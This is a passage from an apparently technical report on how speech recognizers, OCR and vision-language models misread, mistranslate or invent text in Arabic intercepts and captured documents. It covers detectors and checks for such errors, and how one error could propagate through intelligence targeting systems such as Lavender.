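A linguist can compare the output of two recognizers and start checking where they disagree. In the test by Borodin and colleagues, at least one of the other two recognizers correctly transcribed 54% of the audiobook words that the first one missed. But all three missed 21.6% of the very rare words. Shared failures are also common in some dialects. Mansoor and colleagues found that all eleven systems had error rates above 30% on 21 of the 220 clips in languages other than English. Twenty of the 21 were in Emirati or Saudi Arabic,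 although some of the errors may have been spelling differences. Numbers should also be in one format before the comparison. One OpenAI system in the same test spelled out 45% of the numbers that should have been digits, and each of these would otherwise look like a disagreement.

Place names can be checked against a gazetteer, a list of places with their locations. This check catches names that do not exist, but misses a wrong name that belongs to a real place. Shared names are also common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) found that 17.1% of 51,249 place names in a worldwide collection belong to more than one place. Tripoli in Libya and Tripoli in Lebanon, for example, have the same name in Arabic. A correct name can also fail the check, because places have different names in different languages. *Digital gazetteers* (2025) notes that names also change over time.

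Plotting a coordinate on a map reveals errors that place a convoy in the sea or a meeting on a cliff. The check works poorly in a town, where a coordinate that is off by 100 m usually falls on another, equally plausible building.

Call metadata can support or contradict a reading. Air traffic researchers such as Li and colleagues match spoken callsigns against a list of aircraft that were nearby, and an agency could compare a name with the people a caller usually phones. The time of the call also shows which date "tomorrow" refers to. However, callers often discuss people they have never phoned and places far from either of them, so a mismatch is a reason to listen again but does not prove an error. A match is weak evidence if the recognizer chose the name from the same list.

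The record should keep each name and date in the original script beside the English. An analyst can then search for one Arabic spelling instead of a dozen English ones, and a linguist can see whether "Salim" was *Sālim* or *Salīm*. For a call, the Arabic is only the recognizer's guess, so it needs to be checked against the audio, as the English does. Two people can share a name in any script, so a report should identify someone by name and a second detail, such as a birth date or a father's name, from a source other than the transcript.

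## Reading captured documents by machine

A linguist can check a doubtful word against the paper document in seconds, but only after someone has noticed the word and found it on the page. Newer reading software makes both tasks harder because it often produces clean text for damaged passages and may not record where on the page each line came from.

### What captured papers look like

A box of captured papers might contain handwritten letters, stamped forms, faint carbon copies, and water-damaged notebooks with ink showing through from the other side of the page. Some items exist only as phone photographs that a soldier took at an angle in a dark room. Developers have started to test machine reading under such conditions. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), for example, physically re-creates 1,355 pages in five versions each, including versions with warped paper and uneven light.

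Dirt and fading make Arabic script especially hard to read, because several letters share a shape and differ only in their dots. *Bint* ("girl") and *nabt* ("plants") have the same outline and differ only in the positions of two dots. In the digits most Iraqis use, zero is a dot, so a speck of dirt after a 3 can turn it into 30. Many papers also mix scripts, such as a right-to-left Arabic parts list that includes a serial number in Latin letters.

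People can often still read text under a stamp or a crossing-out, but *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that leading vision-language models failed badly on altered characters that people read easily.

### Two ways to read a page

The older method runs separate programs in sequence. OCR software straightens the image, finds the lines of text and reads each line from the shapes of its characters. Many systems use the CTC method described earlier, which here assigns letters to thin slices of the line instead of slices of sound. The software then puts the lines in reading order, and another program translates them.

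A vision-language model can read the whole page in one pass. Software shrinks the image to a size the model accepts and divides it into small squares. The model then writes the text one token at a time, as Whisper does from sound. It can also translate the page directly into English, but this leaves no Arabic text to check, as with direct speech translation.

| On the page | Typical OCR error | Typical vision-language error |
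|---|---|---|
| Line torn off halfway | Stops, or adds stray characters | Completes the sentence |
| Smeared word | Broken string of letters | Plausible word |
| Misspelled word | Keeps the spelling, or misreads a letter | Corrects the spelling |
| Empty table cell | Leaves it empty, or shifts the next figure into it | Fills in a likely figure |

A fair number of traditional OCR errors also look like normal text, though the share is lower than for vision-language models. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on 3,197 lines from printed Arabic books. Only the vision-language models got stuck in loops or switched to Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. When the vision-language models misread a word, the result was a real Arabic word 44.5% of the time, compared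 with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken.

Visible nonsense also protects the analyst only if the translation program doesn't smooth it away, so the OCR text should stay beside the translation.

### Invented words on damaged pages

The closest public match to a captured archive is a set of 175 pages from the files of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 reading systems on these pages in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. They used only models that run on local computers because the archive is sensitive, and an intelligence agency might well have to do the same.

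Character error rate works like word error rate but counts letters instead of words. On the median page, it was 1.7% for the vision-language model Qwen 3.6 and 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program. But Qwen did so badly on a few pages that its average rate was slightly worse than docTR's, at 11.2% against 10.2%. Qwen still got far more whole words right on average.

Gardella and colleagues instructed the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Most of the models shown still wrote plausible words for one patch that had no readable text. Models also added names to clearly legible lists and replaced people and countries with others. In a file on detainees, an added name could lead investigators to pursue someone the document never mentioned. The paper gives examples of these errors but does not count them, so it does not show how often models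 invent content.

Sometimes a model recognizes the type of document but little else. *CHURRO* (2025) includes an 18th-century Dutch letter that a model could not read. The text the model produced instead included the sentence "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

Models also change text that is legible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in typed documents and rendered the results as sharp images. Of the scrambled English words that the model olmOCR got wrong, it had restored 59% to their original spelling. The share was 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Tesseract, docTR and Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of all scrambled words, with a rate as high as 10% for six-letter words and zero for words of eight or more letters.

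The scrambled words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words in the original documents, but 2.9% of the untouched words in documents that contained scrambled ones.

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Arabic, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Thoroughly scrambling the letters within words raised the character error rate by 11 to 26 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 for the traditional programs. The vision-language models may have been rewriting the scrambled words, or they may simply have trouble with unfamiliar strings. Either problem would matter for captured papers, which contain code names, serial numbers and foreign names that the writer spelled by ear.

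### Results on Arabic and on handwriting

*KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) tested machine reading of Arabic on 3,760 images from 12 collections. The table gives character error rates for some of the collections.

| Material | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic printed text | 1% | 23% | 14% |
| Handwritten paragraphs (KHATT) | 19% | 45% | 67% |
| Historical pages (HistoryAr) | 28% | 51% | 72% |
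| Handwritten lines (Muharaf) | 33% | 56% | 77% |

These models are old now, but handwriting is still difficult. *ATHAAR* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a character error rate of about 17% on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts and a word error rate of about 62%. The gap between the two figures is about what one would expect. If a word has five letters and each has an independent 17% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

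1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

A modern note should be easier than a medieval treatise, unless the writer was in a hurry.

Specialist models aren't always more accurate. CHURRO-3B, built for historical documents in 46 languages, had a character error rate of 76.5% in the same test. Training on closely matching material seems to matter more. In the test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, Kraken, trained on similar Arabic books, had a median error rate of 3.1%. The vision-language models had rates of 10.5% to 20.8%, and Tesseract, trained mainly on synthetic or modern print, had 24.6%. An agency that captures thousands of forms from one ministry might therefore benefit from training a small recognizer on a few hundred of them.

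Simulated damage makes a test too easy. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests document parsing on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real-world version that someone photographed, scanned or shared. Compared with the clean pages, average scores were 3.3 points lower on the digitally degraded pages and 11.6 points lower on the real-world ones.

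All these error rates mix invention with misreading. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two using 400 images, including identity cards and receipts, with some characters blurred or covered. A model should read any character that a person could still recognize, and leave a blank where nobody could. On the damaged characters, GPT-4o scored 36%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%, and a much smaller model that the team had trained for the task 61%.

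The result suggests that developers can train a model to leave blanks. It is less useful for measuring how often the other models invent text, because one score covers both partly and fully hidden characters. GPT-4o also scored even lower on clear characters, at 23%. It reads receipts well in other tests, so it probably lost many of those points because of the answer format.

Ordinary training can teach a model to guess at text it cannot read. *Hawkeye* (2026), which presents a model for reading illegible text in video, notes that some of its training labels may include words no longer visible in the frame. A developer creates the same incentive to guess by digitally damaging a clean page but keeping the full original text as the correct answer.

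### The Xerox scanners

Scanning software can change a digit before a text-recognition program receives the image. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox office scanners did this, and he documented the case in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. *A New Source of Data Errors* (Higham, 2014) describes one of his examples, in which many 6s came out as 8s.

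The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* explains that the scanner saved space by storing small image patches and reusing them in place of similar ones. A 6 in small print could be replaced by a copy of an 8 from elsewhere on the page. The copy was a sharp, normal digit, so it didn't look wrong.

Xerox said the fault would not occur with factory settings, but Kriesel reproduced it with those settings, and Xerox then confirmed it, according to Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*.

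If lossy compression replaces a digit in a scan, no later check of the scan can recover the original, and two reading programs would agree on the wrong digit. Agencies should save scans with lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly, and keep the paper. They should also scan in color, because a blue stamp over black handwriting is much easier to separate that way.

### Choices for the operator

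Software can lose the detail in a sharp scan by shrinking it. Karamolegkou and colleagues limited images to about one million pixels, while an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has 8.7 million. Fitting the page within that limit shrinks each side to about a third of its length, so an Arabic dot half a millimeter wide goes from six pixels wide to two. At that size, two neighboring dots can merge into one.

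Cutting the page into overlapping pieces keeps the detail and removes a source of wrong guesses. When Qwen3-VL-4B failed to read a marked word in the tests by Lee and colleagues, it often substituted a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, which it could not do if the rest of the page were missing. The operator should cut around stamps, tables and blocks of handwriting, leaving enough margin to keep the dots above and below each line. Enlarging a poor scan is no substitute. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) first read scanned figures only nine pixels tall at their original size, because enlarging them adds no information and can create false shapes.

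Letting a model examine an image in several steps also helps. *Hawkeye* reports a substantial gain from this method, which takes one to seven minutes per image. Even at one minute a page, one copy of the model would need more than 200 years to process the Qatar center's 114 million pages, so the method makes sense only for important pages.

Instructions help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told two models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors caused by altered words fell by roughly 30% to 50%, but errors on normal text rose slightly. For tables, a prompt in *MInfoVisQA* (2026) includes instructions to keep empty cells and "record uncertainty rather than silently inventing text". That wording is worth copying, but the Uruguayan pages show why an agency has to test whether its model follows it.

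An agency can test how a model handles illegible text by taking pages with known text and staining or rubbing out several hundred words until two linguists cannot read them. The agency then counts how many of those words the model marks as illegible, how many it omits and how many it invents. It should also count the clear words that the model marks as illegible, because a model that marked every word as illegible would otherwise get a perfect score.

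Comparing transcriptions from two programs can also reveal invented text. In the Uruguayan archive, different models wrote different words for the same unreadable patch, so a comparison would have flagged it. A traditional program and a vision-language model make a good pair, since Gardella and colleagues saw signs that the two kinds fail in different places. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two readers can make the same mistake. In one of the books that Zhou and Snyder used, a typist and a machine both read a broken "42" as "12".

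Where two versions differ, a linguist should determine the correct reading from the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct each transcript without access to the page image, which made the Arabic transcripts worse for six of the seven systems.

To check a doubtful passage against the original, the linguist has to find it quickly in the page image. Traditional OCR locates each line before reading it, so it can save the coordinates with the text. Many vision-language models return only text. Some, such as DeepSeek-OCR-2, also generate coordinates, but these can be wrong, just as the text can. It is safer to have a separate program find the lines, send each one to the model as its own image, and store that image with the output.

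This link also exposes some inventions. If a list has 14 handwritten lines and the output has 15 names, one name has no matching line. The link cannot reveal when the model has substituted one name for another, but it lets a linguist compare the name with the handwriting in a few seconds. Reading lines separately removes context that can help with bad handwriting, so an agency may want to keep a full-page reading as the second version.

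### A ledger with a smudged figure

In a table, a correct figure in the wrong row is as harmful as a wrong figure. Zhou and Snyder found that docTR reproduced 99.0% of the digits on clean pages of printed election returns but put only 83.7% of the figures in the right cells. Models can also fill cells with invented numbers. *TEN* (2025) shows a table with some values that appear nowhere in the source, although the source was jumbled text copied from a financial report, not an image.

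Consider a hypothetical handwritten ledger of flour deliveries, with the figures given here in Western digits.

| Recipient | Sacks, on the page | OCR | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salim | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Omar | 3, then a smudge | 3؛ | 30 |
| Yusuf | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The OCR program has turned the smudge into an Arabic semicolon, which nobody would take for a number. The model has written 30, a common round figure. Without the total, nothing in the model's version would look wrong. But 12 + 30 + 18 is 60, which doesn't match the total, so a simple program can flag the column.

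Zhou and Snyder never use a column's total to fill in a missing figure, because any other error in the column would carry over into it. Subtraction gives Omar 65 − 12 − 18 = 35 sacks, but the Arabic digits for 2 and 3 look alike, and if Salim really received 13, Omar's figure should be 34. The clerk may also have added wrongly. Of 2,201 columns that Zhou and Snyder checked in the Wisconsin books, 118 did not match their printed totals even though two readers had confirmed the figures.

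The software should therefore record "3[illegible]" and link it to the image of that cell. A linguist who opens the image at full resolution may see part of a small ring, which fits the Arabic 5 but not the 4. The entry then becomes "35, second digit smudged, agrees with total". If the ink is gone, the entry should stay "3[illegible]", and both the entry and any English summary should note that the total implies 35 if the other figures are right.

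A matching total is good evidence only when the software's reading is already nearly right. On three very poor pages, all 51 columns that passed the check from Zhou and Snyder's own OCR program were correct, while all 23 that passed from other programs were wrong. The check also misses swapped figures. If the software gives Salim's 12 sacks to Yusuf and Yusuf's 18 to Salim, the column still adds up, so the linguist has to follow each row across the page from the name to the figure.

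## Detecting invented text without a correct version to compare

An agency can count how often a recognizer invents text on test recordings that a linguist has already transcribed. New intercepts have no correct transcript, so researchers have built detectors that work from the recording, the output and sometimes the model's internal numbers. None tested so far is accurate enough to decide alone which text an analyst can trust, but the better ones can help decide which items a linguist should check first.

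### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose an agency processes 100,000 segments, and a detector catches 90% of those with invented text and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows the results if 1% or 10% of the segments contain invented text.

| | 1% invented | 10% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with inventions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 900 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,500 |
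| All flags | 5,850 | 13,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 67% |

The share of flags that are right is called precision, and the share of inventions caught is called recall. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate (the share of segments with inventions), then:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When 1% of segments contain invented text, a linguist has to play six or seven flagged segments, on average, to find one invention. Catching every invention would raise precision (the share of flagged segments that contain an invention) only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Buyers should therefore ask about false alarms before recall.

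On a worse channel, each flag is more likely to be correct, but unflagged text is also more likely to contain an invention. About one unflagged segment in 940 contains an invention at the 1% base rate, compared with one in 87 at 10%.

Most published tests use material with far more inventions than ordinary traffic, so an agency will get lower precision than they report. Many report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are. Others report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher risk score than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

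### Checking a transcript

The easiest signals to compute are the model's confidence, usually the average log probability of its tokens, and the timing checks described earlier, such as counting words per second. Confidence is a poor guide when the audio is noise, because Whisper often assigns invented text a high probability.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested how well such signals work while someone is talking. They used the Whisper large-v3 transcripts of company earnings calls in *HALAS*. Whisper had invented text in 858 of 3,611 clips.

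| Detector | F1 without a correct transcript | F1 with one |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence values | 23.6% | – |
| Language model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 32.8% | 58.7% |
| Text and timing measures combined | 37.7% | 62.8% |
| Whisper's internal states | 62.1% | – |

The text and timing measures included characters per second, repetition, a list of stock phrases, and how well a second program could match the text to the audio. Characters per second was the best single measure, with an AUC of 0.68. The phrase list scored 0.54 and repetition 0.50. These checks are more useful on silent audio, but *HALAS* excludes clips without speech.

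The internal detector is a small network that takes as input the numbers Whisper's decoder computes as it writes each token. It caught 66.7% of the clips with inventions, and 75% of those longer than eight seconds. Of its flags, 58.1% were right. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of clean clips. If 1% of an agency's segments contained inventions, about 7% of its flags would be right.

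Jasiński and colleagues also compared which inventions three detectors caught. All three missed the same 12%, nearly all single short words such as "was", even though two of the detectors had the correct transcript. An extra "was" rarely matters, but adding the equally short Arabic *lā* ("not") reverses an order.

An internal detector needs access to the model, which an agency has if it runs Whisper itself but usually lacks with a commercial service. It also needs labelled examples from similar audio. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on the encoder's raw numbers to predict when the model would invent text over noise. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.77 after training on three sound collections, but 0.62 after training on only the smallest of them. An agency should therefore include noise from its own receivers in the training data.

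### Comparing several outputs

Comparing the output of two recognizers requires extra computing but no labelled examples. However, both may make the same mistake. In *HALAS*, 13 invented words and phrases, including "okay" and "thank you", appeared in the output of all seven recognizers. Four of the recognizers were versions of Whisper and the other three came from Nvidia, so similar training data may be the cause.

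The collection cannot show how often all seven recognizers produce the same invented text, because its makers chose the clips on which the recognizers' outputs differed most. They would have been unlikely to choose a clip for which all seven produced the same false sentence.

An operator can also run one model several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested a version of this called semantic entropy. Software groups the outputs by meaning and computes:

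H = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) · ln P(Cₖ)

Here P(Cₖ) is the total probability of the outputs in group k. If every translation has the trucks leaving on Friday, H is 0. If the probability is split evenly between Friday and Thursday, H is about 0.69. A model that invents the same text every time also has an H of 0, so low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. Detectors that used internal states did better than both sampling methods in the study.

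Disagreement between translators is a fairly weak signal too. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this signal on 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture, which three language models translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Software measured how far each translation was from the average of the other two. Checking the 20% that differed most would find an estimated 41% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random check. Checking the passages with the rarest Pali wording instead would find 49%, and using a score that combines both measures would raise this to 61%.

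Rarity is an attractive signal because software can compute it before translating anything. An agency could send messages with unusual wording to a linguist first. This would not help with code words that are also common words, such as "figs".

### Comparing a translation with its source

Every check in this group compares the English with the Arabic text. If the speech recognizer invented an Arabic sentence and the translator rendered it correctly, the two match and the checks do not detect the invented sentence.

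**Sentence similarity** requires a model trained on both languages. LaBSE, a widely used one from Google, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that are translations of each other. It catches translations unrelated to the source but can miss a few invented words in an otherwise correct translation. In an example from *HalOmi*, a machine translator turned a date stamp into a Spanish phrase about a social security bill, and the similarity was 0.09. When a translator added "of Representatives" to a sentence about the Speaker of the House, the similarity was 0.96 because the rest of the sentence matched.

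*HalOmi* was the first broad test of such detectors. Dale and colleagues measured how well each one ranked the worst translations by NLLB, a model from Meta, above the others. Ranking by chance would score 0.5. The best scores averaged 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data, including Arabic and Russian, and 0.79 for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Most detectors that relied on outside models did much worse in those three languages, presumably because the models had been trained on little text in them.

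Another method had done well in an earlier German-English study but was close to chance in *HalOmi*, so a vendor's result in one language is weak evidence about another. The *HalOmi* test was small, with 145 to 197 examples per language pair according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which presents a later detector.

The translator's own confidence was the steadiest signal for whole sentences across the 18 directions. It also raised false alarms on short, rare text, such as the name "Kemet", which the model had correctly left unchanged. Intercepts are full of names, so an agency should expect many of these. For single words in well-supported languages, a contrastive version worked better:

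d = log p(word | earlier words, source) − log p(word | earlier words, empty source)

Suppose a translator gives "prayers" a probability of 0.50 with the Arabic sentence and 0.48 without it. Then d is only 0.04, which suggests the word came from the language prior. A correct but predictable word can also have a low d.

**Quality estimation** uses a model trained on human-scored translations to predict a score from the source and the translation. Vasileva and Sim trained their company's model further on artificial additions, then tested it on their 197 English-Italian segments. The model raised no false alarms but caught only 4 of the 22 additions. Metzger found that a public quality-estimation model ranked Pali translations almost at random.

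**Word alignment** links each word of the translation to a word in the source and flags any run of words with no link. Vasileva and Sim flagged runs of two or more words, which caught 17 of the 22 additions but also flagged 59 sentences that had no addition. Some of these false alarms arose because Italian needed three words for the English "get". The five missed additions were single words, such as "breathtaking" before a view of the sea. Flagging single words would have caught more of them, but with too many false alarms.

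### The Sinhala test

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation, which previously had no labelled data. They created false translations from 7,500 correct sentence pairs through edits such as swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites. The detector labels each English word as supported or invented, and flags a sentence if it labels any word as invented.

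A detector trained this way might learn only to spot edited English. The researchers tested this by pairing correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, and the detector flagged all of them, so it does use the source. But a detector trained on the English alone reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the full detector, so the edits also leave clues in the English that real inventions may lack.

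They then combined the detector with the translator's confidence and LaBSE similarity, which hardly helped. With the original weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, F1 fell from the detector's own 96.3% to 92.7%. The best weights were 0% for confidence and 10% for LaBSE, which left F1 unchanged and raised the AUC from 0.972 to 0.979.

These scores come from test data in which half the translations were false. The detector caught 97.7% of the false translations and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the correct ones. If 1% of translations were false, about 18% of its flags would be right.

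Finally, the detector checked eight systems' real translations of 1,485 sentences. The number flagged per system ranged from 51 (for a small NLLB model) to 433 (for OPUS-MT, an open model). At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the detector would flag about 67 sentences even if every translation were correct. The 51 flags are therefore no evidence that the NLLB model invented anything, but 433 is far more than false alarms at that rate would explain. Nobody checked the flagged sentences by hand, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that the detector flags too much real output. It tends to flag harmless synonyms, such as "said" for "stated", and pronouns that English grammar requires.

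### Translating back

Back-translation translates the English back into the source language and compares the result with the original. It is most useful to people who write in their own language for a reader of another. An English-speaking doctor, for example, can check a Spanish medication instruction by reading its back-translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm-machinery manuals, cites a test in which back-translation exposed a critical error to physicians more often than quality estimation did. But the method can also give false reassurance. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), people translating from English into Czech and Estonian became more confident when given back-translations, but their translations did not improve.

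An intelligence analyst starts with a machine translation from Arabic into English. Translating the English back produces Arabic, which the analyst cannot read, so a linguist or a program has to compare it with the original. The analyst could instead translate the English into Arabic and back, then compare the two English versions, but this would not show whether the first one matched the original. An invented sentence such as "The road is open and the men are ready" is easy to translate, so it comes back almost unchanged.

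Even a careful comparison in Arabic misses some errors. If *tadhhab* meant "you go" and the translator chose "she goes", translating the English back can still produce *tadhhab*, which matches the original. A correct translation can also fail the comparison because of an error in translating back into Arabic. *SemMT* (2020), which uses round trips to test translation software, notes that it is unclear which of the two translations caused a mismatch.

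*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) includes a variant in which software writes questions about the original text and answers them from both the original and the back-translation. Different answers reveal a changed detail. But questions based on the original will rarely cover something that appears only in the translation, so this variant is poorly suited to finding additions.

Round-trip translation is better for ranking translation systems than for checking single sentences. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings for six models. *INVAR-Agri* reports that round-trip scores are weakly related to human ratings for single sentences.

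### Language models as judges

A language model can also grade a translation directly, given the source and the output. Metzger had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score Pali translations from 0 to 100 without a human translation for comparison. On a sample of 3,000, the worst-scoring 10% contained 81.6% of the major errors. A reviewer of those 300 translations would have found a major error in more than half of them, compared with 6.9% of the whole sample. Back-translation added little by comparison.

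The result somewhat overstates how well the judges perform. The same three models had labelled the major errors, though with a published human translation to compare against. As a check, Metzger, who is trained in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand, and the models' scores were still the best signal. The judges may also have been trained on English versions of these scriptures, which could not happen with a new intercept.

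A panel made up mostly of the models that produced the translations did clearly worse, even though no model graded its own work. This is a problem for an agency that can run only a few models on its classified network. If its best model is already the translator, it has no stronger model to use as a judge.

For transcripts, a judge that gets only text has much less evidence to use, because an invented sentence such as "Tell your brother to bring the others" can look ordinary, and only the recording can show that nobody said it. Gemini's F1 of 32.8% came from a text-only test.

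### Detectors in low-resource languages

Datta and colleagues asked whether detectors fail in the same languages as the models they monitor. They gave four language models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was about two-thirds lower in Urdu than in English. The AUC of a detector that used the models' internal states fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.70.

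That detector was trained on labelled Urdu answers. When Datta and colleagues trained it only on English, its AUC in Urdu was about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages brought it back to 0.67. The models were answering short factual questions, so the figures may not apply to translation. Still, an agency that buys a detector trained on English should not expect it to work in Pashto until linguists have labelled Pashto examples for it.

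### An order of checks

Running a quick check first makes the next one more useful, because a larger share of the segments it examines contain inventions. In the opening example, the first detector flagged 5,850 segments, of which 900 contained inventions. If a second, equally accurate detector examined only the flagged segments, it would catch 810 of the 900 and raise about 250 false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be right. However, the two detectors together would miss 190 inventions, compared with 100 for the first alone. These figures also depend on the detectors' mistakes being unrelated, which is optimistic.

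| Check, from cheap to costly | What it needs | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, loops and stock phrases | Recording and transcript | Inventions of normal length while someone is talking |
| Model confidence | Saved token probabilities | Inventions the model rates as likely |
| Sentence similarity, quality estimation | Both texts and a model that knows both languages | Small additions, and anything the recognizer invented |
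| Word alignment | The same | One-word additions, and anything the recognizer invented |
| Internal states | Access to the model and labelled examples in the language | A third of the inventions in *HALAS*, including many single words |
| Second recognizer or translator | More computing | Inventions that both systems make |
| Back-translation or a language-model judge | A strong model, preferably not the translator | Anything the recognizer invented |
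| Linguist with the recording or page | Time | Passages that nobody can make out |

Most of these checks miss small inventions inside otherwise correct sentences. When a translator added "North Korea's" before a mention of a missile program, the addition fitted the topic and barely changed the sentence's overall meaning. Alignment is the automatic check most likely to catch it, since the added words match nothing in the source. Comparison with a second translator's version might also reveal the addition, if that version leaves it out.

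Of the 76 flags that alignment raised on such additions, 59 were false alarms. That rate is too high for checking every intercept, but acceptable for the few sentences that an analyst wants to quote in a report. A linguist should compare those sentences with the recording even if no check flags them. Linguists should also examine a random sample of unflagged segments, because the flags alone cannot show how much the detectors miss.

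## What an error does when no linguist reviews the output

One Arabic word can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press (AP) for a February 2025 investigation that a machine translator had confused the two, and that the person verifying the translation missed the mistake at first. The officer caught it because he happened to be there. People who had only talked about money could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

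This was a mistranslation, not a fabrication, since the speaker did say the word. But a wrong word passes through an intelligence system in much the same way whether the software misheard it, mistranslated it or made it up.

### From a phone call to a commander

Suppose a shopkeeper says in Arabic, "The payment will reach you on Thursday," the translation reads, "The launcher grip will reach you on Thursday," and nobody catches the mistake.

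The translation goes into a search index, which lists the calls that contain each word. A search for "launcher" now returns the shopkeeper's call, and may still do so years later. If a linguist corrects the translation, the old wording remains in any copy that an analyst or another program has already made.

Software can also check every new call for certain words and alert an analyst to each match. Because the words are usually rare, most alerts can be false, as with detectors of invented text. If 100 of a million calls mention a launcher, the software might recognize 80 of them but also write a word for launcher by mistake in one of every 5,000 other calls, or about 200. Although it handles 99.98% of those other calls correctly, 200 of its 280 alerts (71%) are false.

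An alert for a common word can be useless even when the translation is correct. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post reported that Hamas members often said *batikh*, "watermelon", when they meant a bomb. The Israeli system could not tell whether a speaker meant a bomb or the fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" asked a person familiar with the work.

The alert then leads an analyst or a program to attach the call to the shopkeeper's profile. In the Israeli systems AP described, a profile includes the time of each call and the names and numbers of the people on it, but an analyst must take an extra step to read the translated transcript or play the audio. An analyst in a hurry may therefore see that the shopkeeper has a weapons-related call without seeing the sentence that triggered the alert. The call may also appear in the profile of the man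 he was talking to.

A profile can also be used to calculate a score. Lavender, an Israeli program, rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, and an officer who used it told AP that its inputs include intercepted calls. According to the Post, being named in Hamas files could also raise a person's score. A mistranslated call could therefore raise a score, and so could a name that a vision-language model added to a captured list. Neither AP nor the Post describes a case in which this happened, but if it did, a reviewer could not identify the mistaken word from the score alone.

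By this point, one error can look like several pieces of evidence. The shopkeeper has an alert, a higher score and a suspicious contact, all from one sentence. Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had to confirm each entry in the military's list of targets with at least two independent sources, the Post reported. That rule gives little protection if the analyst cannot see that two items come from the same call. Two people told the Post that when the war began, the military required only one piece of human-derived evidence to support a Lavender prediction, down from two.

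The text is next summarized as "Subject arranges delivery of launcher parts for Thursday." The summary leaves out the phrase "launcher grip", which is odd enough that a weapons specialist might have asked about it. Finally, the summary reaches a commander. The Post found that reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from software. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commanders did not get it with the report. "Everything was treated as the same," said one former senior official, who doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the difference.

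The error can also affect how people interpret later calls. If the shopkeeper later says he is sending figs to the farm, an analyst who has read his profile may suspect a code. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military reserves, told AP that confirmation bias can stop people from investigating for themselves, and that some may be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

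### Missing words and missing calls

An omission passes through the same system without alerting anyone. Suppose the shopkeeper mumbled in a second call that the payment was for his daughter's school fees, and a voice activity detector discarded the sentence as noise. A linguist who reviews the first call may find the mistranslation. If the linguist misses it, a search for "school fees" won't find the second call, which could have cleared the shopkeeper.

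Someone eventually checks most false alerts, so the agency can learn from them, but no one checks the calls that the software failed to flag. An agency that judges its software by reviewing alerts will therefore learn about inventions and mistranslations but very little about omissions.

An empty search can also mislead an analyst into reporting that a man never discussed weapons. If the software recognizes 80% of launcher words, and the man mentioned launchers in three calls, the chance of missing all three is:

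0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

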